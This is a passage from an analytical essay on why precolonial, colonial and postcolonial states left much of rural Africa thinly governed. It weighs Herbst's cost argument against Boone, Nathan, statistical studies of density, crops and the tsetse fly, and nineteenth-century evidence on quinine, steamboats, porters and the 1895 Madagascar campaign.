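Population density and distance from the capital are poor guides to who held power in the countryside. Boone (2003), in *Political Topographies of the African State*, argues that how a government rules a region often depends on who holds power there. Relations of property, production and authority differ from place to place, so regional elites differ in their political influence and economic needs. On her account, government is uneven because the capital bargains with the provinces rather than deciding alone where to govern. She compares six sub-regions of Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, and in *Mapping Political Topography in Africa*, a chapter of the same book, she observes that rural politics can vary widely even between close neighbours. These differences pose a problem for Herbst's argument because neighbouring regions often have a similar climate and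 lie about as far from the capital.

Boone's later article gives examples from the decades after independence. The governments of Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire could both reach their farmers and wanted their money, but they handled it differently. Senegal's central rulers let the wealth they extracted from export crops collect in provincial cities, which powerful figures in the regime ran as personal fiefdoms. In Côte d'Ivoire, the central government made sure that all the proceeds reached the capital, where the head of state handed them out to relatives and favourites. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah split the Ashanti Region in two to weaken his opponents there and strengthen his allies in the new region of Brong-Ahafo.

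Because these regions were valuable, Herbst could accept most of Boone's findings. His theory is mainly about whether a government will pay to rule a place, while hers is more about how it rules once it is there. He could also count whatever a government must concede to a local elite as part of *C*. But *C* would then depend on local social structure as well as on distance and density, and he could no longer predict it from his population figures. Two districts with equally scattered populations might cost very different amounts to rule if one had a chief who would cooperate and the other had no one who could make an agreement for everyone.

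Boone's work also makes it harder to identify a refuge. Across much of Africa, independent governments claimed legal ownership of rural land but let local authorities decide who could farm it. Most people got land as members of an ethnic community, often under a chief whose position the state had helped to create or preserve. A visitor might meet no official and conclude that the state was absent, even though its law upheld the local authorities' power to allocate land. Some areas that look ungoverned on a map of government offices were therefore under indirect rule, and their inhabitants had not escaped the state as the people of Scott's hills had.

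### States that keep their distance

Slater and Kim, who think rulers care more about preventing challenges than about revenue, take all their cases from Southeast Asia. The most useful cases are three insurgencies after the Second World War, because the threat to the government changed much faster than the terrain did.

In British Malaya, squatter communities of ethnic Chinese on the edge of the jungle grew during the Japanese occupation of 1942–45, when thousands fled repression in the cities. Slater and Kim recount that after the war officials hardly administered these settlements and saw no urgency in doing so. When communists based there rebelled in 1948, the British first tried force alone. A 1949 government report advised that the campaign could not succeed without effective administration, but officials provided very little of it before 1952, even in the "New Villages" to which they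 had forcibly moved the squatters. Government expanded greatly only after the assassination of Henry Gurney, the most senior British official in the colony.

Indifference explains this case well. The settlements were close to the cities, and the government ignored them when they seemed harmless, then moved in once it believed nothing else would end the rebellion. The British spent far more at the end than at the beginning, so *B* may have risen along with *T*. But if they could raise the money under pressure, lack of means was probably not the main reason they had neglected the settlements earlier.

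The Philippine government responded to the rural Huk rebellion by arming local police forces and tolerating landlords' private armies. By 1950 the rebels seemed capable of taking over the state. Ramon Magsaysay, the new defence minister, merged the national constabulary with the army and disbanded the private forces. Once the rebellion was under control, the central state withdrew from the countryside again. It had entered when threatened, so it can hardly have stayed out earlier because it couldn't get in. But provincial landowners had their own reasons for wanting it gone, so the withdrawal also looks like one of Boone's bargains.

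Burma shows how violent a government can be towards people it does not try to administer. From the 1960s the army used a strategy called the Four Cuts to deprive Karen and other minority rebels of food, funds, intelligence and recruits, and it emptied whole areas. Slater and Kim cite a conservative estimate that four decades of these campaigns killed 500,000 people on the frontier. They interpret the lack of administration as the government's choice, but they also describe a civil service too weak to collect revenue effectively, so Burma may have been unable to govern the hills even if its generals had wanted to.

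Herbst's theory can accommodate these cases if *T* covers rebels as well as foreign rivals. In Malaya, on this reading, the government went in when the threat justified the cost. But "where it paid" then no longer refers to money. And in Burma, the state met a greater threat by expelling and killing people instead of governing them, so a rise in *T* does not by itself predict that a state will rule a refuge.

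Nathan raises a different objection in *The Scarce State* (2023), arguing that a state can greatly change a place where it is hardly present. He studies northern Ghana, which governments have largely neglected since colonial rule began. The first chapter, *Politics of State Scarcity*, traces to Herbst the common assumption that the state has the least effect where it is least present. Nathan thinks this is often wrong. In *Scarce states are not always weak states*, he summarises his finding that isolated government actions in the north had large and lasting effects, and that even brief contact with the modern state transformed precolonial institutions. In some cases, a policy changed such regions more than it changed places where it was applied much more heavily. He argues that the consequences included political dynasties, clientelism and violence.

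This is plausible because where a government provides almost nothing, the few people who gain an office or another advantage from it may end up far ahead of their neighbours. Nathan adds that states can help create the strong local societies that later appear to dominate them. A powerful local family may therefore owe its position to the state, so its power does not prove that the state never penetrated the district.

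Nathan's evidence is compatible with Herbst's account of costs. Herbst asks why governments maintain so little presence in the hinterland, while Nathan asks what effects that small presence has. A cheap intervention with large effects may even reduce the need for an expensive administration. But Nathan's evidence counts against treating thinly governed people as undisturbed. A government might decide that a district is not worth ruling and still, through one or two decisions, break up the way of life that people there had kept outside its control.

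### What the comparisons can establish about motive

Herbst's history makes it unlikely that inaccessibility alone kept the African interior thinly governed. If it had, colonial rulers with the resources of industrial Europe should have brought much more of the countryside under close control, but outside the settler colonies they mostly did not. Thin government can still have had different causes in different periods. A king may have left a region alone because he could not supply an army there, a colonial governor because governing it would not pay, and a president because he lacked working trucks.

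Cases in which one state changed its behaviour are better evidence of motive than comparisons between continents. Europe and Africa differed in population density, transport, disease, crops and neighbours, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each factor contributed. Malaya had the same terrain, the same colonial power and many of the same people before and after 1948, so there are fewer explanations for the change other than the growing threat. Historians still need the officials' reports and correspondence to know whether officials had earlier considered governing the squatters and given up, or had never seriously thought about it.

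The written record is thinnest for the precolonial rulers, who matter most for explaining the long survival of refuges. The colonial period is much better documented, but it involved fewer independent decisions than the number of colonies suggests. The 44 colonial capitals belonged to a handful of empires whose officials copied one another and answered to the same few treasuries, so the 28 on the coast represent fewer than 28 separate judgements that the interior was not worth having.

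## Statistical tests of density, terrain and disease

Precolonial rulers left few records of why they stayed out of a region, but anthropologists later described hundreds of the peoples those rulers governed or left alone. Economists have used these descriptions to test which conditions were associated with having a state. Their usual measure is political centralization, the number of levels of authority above the local community. A people whose villages answer to no outside authority has no levels, a petty chiefdom has one, and a large state has three or four.

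### Population density

James Robinson, one of the critics of Herbst's book, later tested its argument about density statistically. *Political Centralization in Pre-Colonial Africa* (Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson, 2013) uses a sample of 186 societies from around the world, 40 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropologists had chosen the sample to limit the number of closely related peoples. Population density is coded in seven steps, from less than one person per five square miles to more than 500 per square mile.

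Outside Africa, each step up in population density is associated with about 0.36 more levels of authority, after controlling for location and disease. A society three steps denser than another tends to have about one more level. Within Africa the figure is about 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson point to the Igbo and Tiv of Nigeria and the Kikuyu of Kenya, who lived close together on fertile land without central rulers. The Tswana of southern Africa had states on poor, thinly settled land.

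The correlation outside Africa could arise because dense populations produce states, because states make populations grow, or because something else encourages both. To isolate the first effect, Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson use agricultural potential, an index of slope, soil and climate, as an instrument. An instrument changes density but should affect centralization only through density, so any centralization it predicts must be due to density. With this method, each step in density adds about 0.6 levels in the whole sample. The estimate for Africa alone is 0.5, but it is not statistically significant.

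The African estimate is nearly as large as the worldwide one, but it is too imprecise to be statistically significant. Its standard error is 0.45, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to more than twice the worldwide figure. That is too uncertain to confirm the paper's conclusion that density goes with centralization worldwide but not in Africa. The paper acknowledges that agricultural potential predicts density only weakly among the 40 African societies, and it calls its results preliminary. The simple comparison is better evidence that Africa differs, because the gap between the African and non-African figures is nearly three times its standard error, though it can't show what causes what.

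The sample is also a little odd because its African societies are more centralized on average than the sample as a whole, while a separate index of state history puts sub-Saharan Africa well behind Europe and Asia.

If the finding holds, it weakens the part of Herbst's argument that predicts states in Africa's more crowded regions, but not his comparison between continents. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson also found that peoples who suffered more attacks from outside were more centralized elsewhere in the world but not in Africa. They count this against theories like Herbst's, but it seems closer to what he would expect, since he thought wars for captives and cattle gave African rulers little reason to control land.

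Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson suggest that social structure matters more than density in Africa. In much of East Africa, men who go through initiation together belong to the same age-set for life. Elsewhere, secret societies and cult groups bind people across family lines. Such ties may make it hard for one lineage to dominate others, though Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson had not yet tested this idea. If it is right, *C* depends partly on how people organise themselves, as it does in Boone's account of rural elites.

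They also tested an idea close to Scott's, that a people is hard to centralize if its members can easily move away after a quarrel. They found no robust link, though they had the necessary data for only 64 societies.

### Trade and crops that rulers could tax

Density affects both cost and revenue, so even a firm result about density would not show which one mattered. Studies of trade and crops come closer to isolating the effect of revenue.

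The political scientist Robert Bates argued in 1983 that people gain most from trade where they can exchange the products of one environment for those of another, and that states arose in such places because traders needed order. He classified 34 precolonial African societies and found that central monarchs were more common among those beside an ecological divide. *Ecology, trade and states in pre-colonial Africa* (Fenske 2011) repeats the test with 440 societies south of the Sahara.

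Fenske measures ecological diversity by squaring the share of a people's territory under each of 17 vegetation types and subtracting the sum of the squares from one. A territory with one type scores 0, and a territory split evenly between two scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. The Yoruba score 0.58 and had three levels of authority above the local community, while the Yako, from the same part of West Africa, score 0 and had none. Across the whole sample, moving from 0 to 0.5 raises the chance that a people had any such authority by about 11 to 13 percentage points.

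Large territories tend to contain more kinds of vegetation and to need more officials, which could produce the link without any trade. But the link remains when Fenske divides the continent into equal squares or controls for population density. Cause and effect are harder to separate, because rulers can change the vegetation, as they did in Ethiopia by regulating the use of forests. Fenske therefore uses the variation in temperature across a territory as an instrument. The estimated effect gets larger, but it is no longer statistically significant if he also controls for any one of elevation, average temperature, ruggedness or distance from the Indian Ocean slave trade. The result is more robust when he predicts the vegetation from climate, soil and location. Even this result relies on varied vegetation as a stand-in for trade.

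The result mostly supports an explanation based on yield, because a ruler near an ecological divide could tax the goods that crossed it. It also weakens Herbst's point that varied environments are expensive to govern. If they are, the gains seem to have outweighed the expense on average, at least within the territory of a single people.

Refuges could exist even where there was trade. Scott's hill peoples lived on an ecological divide, and a lowland king could tax their trade in his own markets without governing the hills, much as Rome taxed trade with Britain.

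Crops differ in how easily a ruler can take them. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that states arose where people depended on cereals, and that land fertility did not matter in itself. Farmers reap grain in a short season and have to store it for the rest of the year, so a tax collector can find it and carry it away. They can harvest cassava, a starchy root, at any time of year, but it rots soon after harvest. Roots and tubers are also about 70 per cent water, which makes them heavy to transport. People who live on them may have plenty to eat but little that a distant ruler could use. In the paper's formal model, a state can exist only if its taxes cover the fixed cost of keeping bandits away, a condition close to comparing *Y* with *C*.

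Mayshar and colleagues first test this on the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of more than 1,200 societies worldwide. Rulers may push their subjects to grow grain, so the correlation between grain and hierarchy could run either way. Their instrument for growing cereals is therefore how much more cereals should yield than roots and tubers on the local land, based on estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. They report that growing cereals had a "considerable positive effect" on the number of levels of authority, while more productive land had none. Peoples who lived on roots and tubers were about as hierarchical as peoples who did not farm.

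This comparison could still reflect some other feature of places that suit cereals. The atlas also over-represents isolated peoples with little hierarchy, as they point out. They therefore follow the territories of 159 present-day countries over the last millennium, during which the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World changed what farmers could grow. Territories became more hierarchical where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals, but not where they only increased output. This design is better because it compares each territory with its own past, so fixed features such as mountains can't explain the result. But the exchange coincided with European conquests, which changed how people were governed for reasons unrelated to crops.

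Among the African societies in Fenske's data, however, those that depended more on roots and tubers tended to be more centralized, other things being equal. This surprised him, and he guessed that it reflected something else about the Bantu-speaking peoples of the forest zone. The result is weak evidence against Mayshar and colleagues, because he included the crops only as a control and did not use an instrument for them. But like the density result, it suggests that worldwide patterns may not hold within Africa.

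The finding about cereals is the most informative of these about yield, because it separates what the land can produce from what a ruler can collect. In a University of Warwick announcement, *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls land that suits roots and tubers "a curse of plenty" because it held back states and economic development. People who wanted to avoid taxes might have seen that as an advantage, but their crops would have protected them only from rulers who wanted taxes, not from slave-raiders or settlers.

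### The tsetse fly

The tsetse fly, which lives only in Africa, carries a parasite that causes sleeping sickness in people and often kills cattle and horses. The fly therefore deprived many African rulers of the animals that carried armies and supplies elsewhere. *The Effect of the TseTse Fly on African Development* (Alsan 2015) tests whether peoples in places that suited the fly were less likely to have states.

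Alsan calculates where the fly could have lived before colonial rule, because no reliable map shows where it did live and because strong states may have been better at controlling it. Laboratory experiments show how temperature and humidity affect the fly's birth and death rates, and she combines these results with climate data for 1871 to estimate how many flies each people's territory could support.

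Where this index is one standard deviation higher, the share of peoples who kept large domestic animals is 23 percentage points lower and population density is lower by about half. The share of peoples with at least two levels of authority, which Alsan counts as centralized, is 7.5 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 33 per cent.

A hot, damp climate might discourage states for other reasons, so Alsan calculates the same index for the tropics outside Africa, where there are no tsetse flies. The index has almost no relation there to centralization or to keeping animals. When she shifts the fly's temperature requirements slightly, the links disappear within Africa too. This is good evidence that the fly itself made a difference.

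But the evidence is much stronger for animals than for states. The effect on centralization disappears when Alsan uses a simpler measure of the conditions in which the fly does best. It is also the only one of her main results to fail the stricter of two corrections for testing many outcomes at once. The effect is modest, too. In a simulation that lowers the index by one standard deviation, the share of centralized peoples in tropical Africa rises from 30 to 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in Europe and Asia.

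The tsetse fly tended to live on fertile land, so poor soil is an unlikely explanation for the lack of states there. But the fly reduced what farmers could get out of that land, because without animals they had no manure and nothing to pull a plough. Low yields and sparse populations left rulers with less to tax, and the lack of pack animals made it more expensive to move soldiers and messages. Alsan's results therefore fit low yield and high cost at least as well as inaccessibility, since armies and porters could still walk into tsetse country.

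The clearest sign that states could not reach some places is an example Alsan quotes from the historian Robin Law. Oyo, a kingdom in what is now Nigeria, relied on cavalry and fought its western neighbour Dahomey. Its horsemen could overrun Dahomey and defeat any army that stood and fought, but they could not operate in the rainy season, presumably because of the disease, and they had trouble finding fodder. Oyo had to limit itself to brief raids and left Dahomey to govern itself in return for tribute.

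Oyo could raid Dahomey but not hold it. This looks like inaccessibility, since Oyo kept attacking and evidently wanted something from the country. But the tribute gave Oyo part of the yield without the expense of governing, so it also had less reason to conquer Dahomey permanently. Dahomey was also a kingdom with its own army, so its survival does not show that the tsetse fly would have protected a scattered people without one.

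### Rough ground and roads

Fenske controls for ruggedness, elevation and distance from the coast, and none of them has a statistically significant link with centralization. Peoples with a major river in their territory tended to be more centralized, which he attributes to trade.

This is weak evidence that mountains failed to protect anyone. Hanson (2018), in *The Current Developing State*, points out that rough ground makes it harder for a government to control its own territory, but mountains and seas also protect it from foreign powers. A mountain people might therefore have no state because its villages were hard to unite, or a strong one because no empire could get in and absorb it. These two effects can cancel out in a count of levels of authority, even if the mountains kept outsiders away in both cases.

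Roads raise a different problem, because governments build them. According to Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson, only the precolonial African societies with the most centralized states, such as Asante, Buganda, Dahomey and Ethiopia, built public works on the scale of roads. If states reach further where there are more roads, that may be because roads help officials travel, or because officials build roads in places they already control. A study of roads can distinguish these explanations only if something other than the government's existing reach determined where the roads went.

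### States can create dense populations

Reverse causation is a particular problem for the argument about density, because in several cases population growth followed state formation. In Rwanda, rulers created a state in the seventeenth century and consolidated it in the eighteenth, but the population did not expand until the nineteenth. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson cite this history and a survey of early Latin American states, which reports that population spikes also tended to come after states formed.

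Their most detailed example is the Kuba kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A ruler called Shyaam founded it, probably in the 1620s, where there had been no state before. Farmers then took up higher-yielding crops from the Americas and began to harvest maize two or even three times a year. Men did not work in the fields until they married, so when they began to marry younger, many young men joined the farm labour force. Output per head doubled. The Lele, who lived across the Kasai River, shared an origin with the kingdom's dominant people and spoke a closely related language. They had no central authority and harvested maize once a year.

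Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson assume, without giving figures, that the Kuba population became denser as well. If they are right, the state probably came before the higher density. A survey from a later century would have found only a dense population with a state on one side of the river and a sparser one without a state on the other. Its readers could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that the Lele had no state because there were too few of them.

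So a refuge may have had few inhabitants partly because it lacked a state to organise farming, and not only because of the land or the slave trade. A ruler might have expected the population to grow under his government, and therefore expected to gain more revenue than was available at the time of conquest.

### Where states arose and where existing states stopped

A more basic limitation is that most of these studies measure where states arose, whereas the survival of refuges depends on which places existing states left alone. Fenske mentions that the *Ethnographic Atlas* records no levels of authority above the local community for the Lapps of northern Scandinavia and the Lolo, an upland people of south-west China. Both lived beside far stronger states, but their score of zero reflects only how they organised themselves and would be the same if there had been no state nearby. A hill people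 with its own paramount chief would score higher, even if it had kept every outside ruler away.

The tests of taxable crops therefore support the indifference explanation only indirectly. If cassava farmers were so hard to tax that no local elite could form a state among them, a neighbouring king probably had little to gain by taxing them either. But the king already had an army and a treasury, so he could attempt conquests that an aspiring local elite could not. He might also have wanted captives or a secure frontier instead of taxes.

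Fenske and Alsan each consider a process that could distort their results but also bears directly on refuges. Fenske worries that states formed for other reasons and then conquered the places with the best trade. He argues against this using histories of individual kingdoms, because he has no data that follow each people over time. If it did happen, it would be direct evidence that existing states sought out high-yield land. Alsan suggests that stronger peoples may have pushed weaker ones into land infested with tsetse flies. Some of the stateless peoples there would then have been refugees from states, and the fly would have helped determine where they could survive. She considers this potentially important but difficult to assess.

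The data are also likely to be worst for remote peoples, who matter most here. Fenske finds that the African societies described earliest were the most centralized, and he suspects that colonial-era anthropologists began with the least remote ones. They would have reached the remote peoples after colonial rule had had more time to change them.

A direct test would start from the frontier of an existing state. It would record what the state could gain from each neighbouring district, how much harm the district's people did, how difficult it was to enter and what the state could spend. It would then compare the districts that the state governed with those it raided, those it failed to conquer and those it never attacked. The datasets in these studies do not record failed conquests, so they cannot distinguish peoples whom no state wanted to rule from those who had defeated several attempts to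 conquer them.

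## What happened when quinine, steamboats and railways made access cheaper

In the nineteenth century, quinine, steamboats and railways made it much easier for Europeans to enter tropical Africa, while the land itself changed little. If Europeans had stayed out because they could not get in, we would expect them to have moved in soon after they could.

The historian Daniel Headrick made the best-known case that these technologies made access cheaper in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). As *Science on the Niger* summarises his argument, advances in steamboats, medicine and weapons gave Western nations new power over nature, and through it power over other peoples. Steamers and quinine, a drug against malaria, got Europeans into Africa, better guns let them defeat the armies they met there, and railways helped them govern what they had taken. *Science on the Niger* objects that this makes technology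 the driving force of empire. But Headrick also thought that cheaper means could create a motive, because a government may start to want a place once it can take it at an acceptable price. In the terms of the cost models, a fall in *C* can bring it below *Y* + *T* as well as below *B*.

### Deaths on the coast

The historian Philip Curtin estimates in *The White Man's Grave* (1961) that between 300 and 700 of every 1,000 Europeans who arrived in West Africa in the later eighteenth century died within a year. The main killer was malaria, followed by yellow fever. People who grew up on the coast caught malaria soon after birth. Many died of it as small children, but the survivors had considerable protection as long as they kept getting reinfected. Europeans were first exposed to it as adults.

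Curtin's figures for later periods show how far the danger fell.

| Group | Years | Deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| European soldiers, West African coast | 1819–36 | 483 |
| Their officers | 1819–36 | 209 |
| Royal Navy's African squadron | 1825–45 | 65 |
| Royal Navy's African squadron | 1858–67 | 27 |
| Officials, Gold Coast | 1881–97 | 76 |
| Officials, Lagos | 1881–97 | 53 |

Comparing the soldiers with the later officials gives a fall in deaths of well over 80 per cent, but officials lived more comfortably than private soldiers. The officers are a fairer comparison and give a fall of between 64 and 75 per cent. Curtin claims only that deaths on shore fell by at least half.

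Quinine only partly explains the fall in deaths. The squadron's death rate fell from 58 per 1,000 in 1840–42 to 27 by 1846–48, but the navy made quinine its usual preventive only after the naval doctor Alexander Bryson reported on the evidence in 1847. Some crews had taken it irregularly before then. The navy had also learned to anchor at least a mile from shore, and doctors on the coast were giving up treatments that killed patients and so had helped keep Europeans out. At the start of a fever, they had commonly drained 20 to 50 of the body's roughly 180 ounces of blood, then given mercury compounds that dehydrated the patient further.

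Quinine comes from cinchona bark, which the British had known since the seventeenth century. In 1768 the physician James Lind recommended regular doses of the bark to people who had already had one attack of fever. Doctors turned against it when it failed to cure yellow fever, which they could not reliably tell from malaria. In the 1840s the naval surgeon T. R. H. Thomson made the important discovery that six to ten grains of quinine had to be taken every day. He stayed free of fever in Africa on this dose, but came down with malaria when he went home to England and stopped taking it.

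Disease restricted what governments attempted. *Patrolling the White Man's Grave*, a study of the British and American patrols against the slave trade, argues that fear of disease shaped where the navies sent their ships. The navies tried coastal steamers and blockades close to shore only after quinine and other remedies came into use. In 1830, after three governors of Sierra Leone had died in three years, the British government decided to withdraw as many Europeans as it could from the colony and eventually to fill their posts with men of African descent.

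That decision fits poorly with the inaccessibility explanation, because it would have kept Sierra Leone under British rule without the British having to live there. The government never fully carried it out, partly because the anti-slavery patrols needed a base and still had public support.

### Three voyages up the Niger

Steamboats reached the Niger before Europeans could survive there. A private expedition by steamer in 1832–34 lost 83 per cent of its European staff, according to Curtin. In 1841 the British government sent its own steamers, fitted with chemical filters to clean the air. The expedition's main aim, according to its *Medical History*, was to end the slave trade, and the government hoped that opening commerce with chiefs along the river would help. The planners meant to steam quickly through the swampy delta to the open savanna, which they believed was healthier. But the filters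 did not stop mosquitoes, the savanna has at least as much malaria as the forest, and 35 per cent of the Europeans died.

The government then ordered the expedition to leave, but a new ministry had taken office since the voyage was planned. Curtin writes that this ministry had less taste for humanitarian ventures anyway and used the death rate as an excuse. The withdrawal is therefore not a clear case of disease defeating a state. A government that cared more about the Niger might have sent a second expedition.

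The next important voyage, in 1854, used the *Pleiad*, a 220-ton iron steamer built for the river at the request of the merchant Macgregor Laird. It could tow two or three barges and carried a 12-pounder gun. According to McConnaha (2024), in *The forgotten man of Africa*, the Edinburgh-trained doctor William Balfour Baikie was meant to be the naturalist and assistant surgeon, but he took charge because the intended commander died soon after the ship reached the island of Fernando Po. According to *Quinine's Role in Exploring Africa* (2019), on the blog Far Outliers, the *Pleiad* steamed 700 miles up the Niger and another 250 up its tributary, the Benue. The crew took quinine as a preventive, and all 66, 12 Europeans and 54 Africans, came back alive.

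Twelve people are a small sample for a medical conclusion. If each European had independently faced the 35 per cent risk of death seen in 1841, the chance of all twelve surviving would have been about 0.6 per cent (0.65^12), so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. But men on one ship are exposed to the same mosquitoes, so their risks were not independent, and since 1841 doctors had also begun to abandon the mercury treatment given on the earlier expedition. Baikie at first thought that choosing the right season had mattered more than quinine. The public credited quinine, and that belief mattered as much to the history of conquest as the drug's actual effect, because governments and investors acted on it.

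### Rivers, porters and trains

A steamer could carry guns and supplies far inland, but only where the water was deep enough. The *Pleiad* went up the Benue in August and turned back at the end of September, during the high-water season. Rapids near Bussa, in what is now western Nigeria, stopped boats coming up the Niger from the sea. The Congo's rapids begin close to the coast, so in the 1880s porters carried steamers past them in pieces to reach the thousands of kilometres of navigable river above. Gunboats could threaten towns on the bank, but people in the hills a few days' walk away were about as hard to reach as before.

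Beyond the rivers, people carried almost everything on their heads, especially where the tsetse fly killed pack animals. This severely limited armies because porters ate part of what they carried, and ate more of it the farther they went. In an invented example, a porter carries 30 kilograms of food, walks 25 kilometres a day and eats one kilogram of the load each day, both going and returning. A depot 100 kilometres away is four days' walk, so the porter eats 8 kilograms and delivers 22. At 300 kilometres, the porter eats 24 and delivers 6.

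| Distance | Delivered per porter | Porters needed for one tonne | Days of work for one tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 22 kg | 46 | about 360 |
| 200 km | 14 kg | 72 | about 1,140 |
| 300 km | 6 kg | 167 | 4,000 |
| 375 km | 0 kg | no number is enough | – |

Tripling the distance multiplies the labour by eleven. At 375 kilometres the porters eat everything they carry, so no budget is large enough to supply a garrison there. This is inaccessibility in the strict sense, and it sets in abruptly, whereas Boulding's line falls steadily with distance.

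Real expeditions went much further than this because they bought or seized food from the villages they passed. That worked only where villages had food to spare. Thinly settled country was therefore both harder to cross and less rewarding to tax, which is another reason low population density makes the two explanations hard to separate.

On the same assumptions, one train that takes 100 tonnes to a town 300 kilometres inland replaces 400,000 days of porters' work. But railways cannot explain the conquest of most of the interior, because they usually came after it. British troops occupied Kumasi, the capital of the Asante kingdom in what is now Ghana, in 1896, and the railway from the coast arrived in 1903. Britain declared a protectorate over Uganda in 1894 and started building the line from Mombasa two years later. The railway around the lower Congo rapids opened in 1898, more than a decade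 after King Leopold II of Belgium claimed the Congo basin.

Governments and companies built the railways to bring out minerals and crops and to move troops. The Kumasi line went first to the gold mines at Tarkwa, and it let the British send soldiers quickly into a kingdom that had rebelled in 1900. Railways made it cheaper to hold and govern land that a state had already entered. They also raised the revenue that land could produce, since nobody could profitably send a heavy, cheap crop 300 kilometres by porter. If a district came under closer rule after the railway arrived, the reason may have been that officials could now get there or that the district now had something to tax.

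### Thirty years between the medicine and the partition

By the end of 1848 the British army was advising governors in West Africa to use quinine as a preventive, and the voyage of the *Pleiad* had publicised it by 1855. European governments did not divide up most of the continent until the 1880s and 1890s. *Europe in Africa in the Nineteenth Century* (1895) calculates that since 1876 France had increased its African lands eightfold and Britain sevenfold. European states had claimed all but about 2.5 million of Africa's 11.9 million square miles. Europeans did not govern much of the land they claimed, but the claims show when governments started to want it.

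A gap of about three decades is hard to explain if fever was all that had kept Europeans out. Better health did have some effects much sooner. Curtin links it to the missionaries who pushed into the Yoruba country, the British capture of Lagos in 1851 and new efforts to use the Niger as a trade route. He concludes that the medical reforms were not a direct cause of the partition but an "important permissive factor", meaning that they made it possible for governments to act on motives that came from elsewhere.

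Headrick's account offers another explanation for the delay. Quinine removed one obstacle, but African armies were still in the way, and Europeans gained a decisive advantage over them only with the breech-loading rifles of the 1860s and 1870s and the machine guns of the 1880s. On this view, the interior stayed inaccessible until Europeans overcame this last obstacle, and the partition followed promptly.

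In 1874 a British army with breech-loading rifles defeated the Asante, burned their capital, Kumasi, and left within days. The British did not return to stay until 1896. They had already shown that they could reach Kumasi and win, so the delay owed a good deal to choice. Britain had sent the army to end Asante attacks towards the coast, and once it had done so the government saw little reason to pay for ruling the interior. Holding Kumasi might also have cost much more than raiding it.

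By 1896 the French and Germans were expanding nearby. The British government had been content to trade from the coast, but now it had to consider that a rival might take the hinterland and tax or block that trade. The rules about claims that European governments had agreed in Berlin in 1885 added to the pressure. As with Tilly's buffer zones, such rivalry makes waiting riskier without making the land richer or the fever milder.

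Rivalry also explains why so many governments moved at once, which gradual improvements in access do not. But rivalry could have this effect only once access had improved. If half of every garrison had still died each year, fewer governments would have entered the race, and each would have had less reason to fear that the others would win.

### French conquests with little quinine

The French record is the strongest evidence against treating medicine as the main cause of colonial expansion. Cohen, in *Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983), argues that French forces used surprisingly little quinine even into the twentieth century, and that they kept dying of malaria at high rates while the empire steadily expanded. One expedition in the western Sudan, roughly today's Mali, lost 280 of every 1,000 Frenchmen.

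The French sent fewer of their own soldiers and recruited Africans in the territories they had conquered to help conquer new ones. Deaths among Europeans fell because fewer Europeans were fighting, and fell again once a colony was quiet, because the soldiers who remained had better housing and communications. Cohen cites a French military doctor's figures showing that deaths per 1,000 fell from 77 in 1837–47 to 11 in 1892 in Algeria, and from 115 in 1861 to 29 in 1892 in Cochinchina, now southern Vietnam. He therefore attributes the lower death rates to the growth of the empire, reversing the usual account.

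His explanation fits the British figures much less well. The navy's death rate halved in the 1840s, decades before Britain conquered much of West Africa, and sailors on blockade duty gained little from barracks on land. The explanation may not fit Algeria perfectly either. The army doctor François Maillot showed there in 1834–35 that prompt, large doses of quinine worked against malaria (Migliani 2023, *Laveran, le médecin militaire*), although his colleagues took years to accept it. Quinine probably saved many lives in some places, but Cohen's stronger point is that a state could build an empire without it.

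Curtin's later book, *Disease and Empire* (1998), supports the same conclusion. Deaths among European soldiers at home and abroad fell by nearly 90 per cent between about 1815 and 1914, but mainly in barracks. Soldiers on campaign, especially in the tropics, still died of disease at rates as high as ever. Medicine had protected the garrisons of conquered countries far more than the troops who had to conquer them. If disease had stopped European states from taking the interior, one would expect death rates on campaign to have fallen first.

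### Madagascar, 1895

Some Europeans called Madagascar the Frenchman's grave because of its reputation for disease. King Radama I, who ruled much of the island until his death in 1828, reportedly boasted that two great generals, forest and fever, protected it. According to a report to Napoleon III in the 1850s, quinine would make the island safe and easy to settle, but France did not go to war there until 1883. The peace treaty of 1885 gave France a base in the far north, among other things.

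French interest in Madagascar grew in the meantime. Promoters from the nearby French colony of Réunion portrayed the island as a land of riches with a healthy highland climate, and France was competing with Britain for influence in the Indian Ocean. In 1895 France sent an army to take the whole island. The sources differ on how many people went and how many died.

| Source | Killed in action | Died of disease | Share of the force |
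|---|---|---|---|
| *The Best in the World* | 7 | 4,189 | 30% |
| *Global Fight against Malaria* | 25 | 5,567 | 26% |
| Migliani | about 15 | 8,000–8,500 deaths in all, 72% from malaria | about 25% |

The totals differ at least partly because the sources count different groups. *Global Fight against Malaria* starts from the 21,600 troops who landed. The percentage in *The Best in the World* (1898), an article in a British medical journal, implies a force of about 14,000, while Migliani's implies more than 30,000. By all three accounts, at least a quarter of the force died, and disease killed hundreds of people for each one who died in battle. In *Malaria and the Cuban Campaign* (1898), the physician Charles Sajous wrote that the human enemy "had been a myth" for one regiment, which he had watched leave Paris in high spirits and return as a handful of invalids after losing more than 900 men.

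The French still took the capital, Antananarivo, at the end of September 1895, and they annexed the island the next year. A state that wanted Madagascar and could send thousands of men could take it despite fever on this scale. But the fever meant heavy losses, which may have persuaded earlier governments that the island was not worth taking.

The French government, however, had expected to lose far fewer men. The campaign therefore shows that France could endure such losses, but not that it would have agreed to them in advance. Much of the loss was also avoidable. During the war, The Spectator blamed overwork, crowded hospitals and an almost complete lack of medicine, "quinine especially". According to *The Best in the World*, the commander had left the medical equipment at the base over his doctors' protests. The same article says that Britain's latest expedition to Asante lost only 4 per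 cent of its men in a climate just as deadly. Its comparisons come from a speech by the head of the British army's medical department, who had every reason to flatter his own service, but the gap between 4 and 30 per cent is too large to dismiss as boasting. Two states that both had quinine could therefore suffer very different losses in taking control of a territory.

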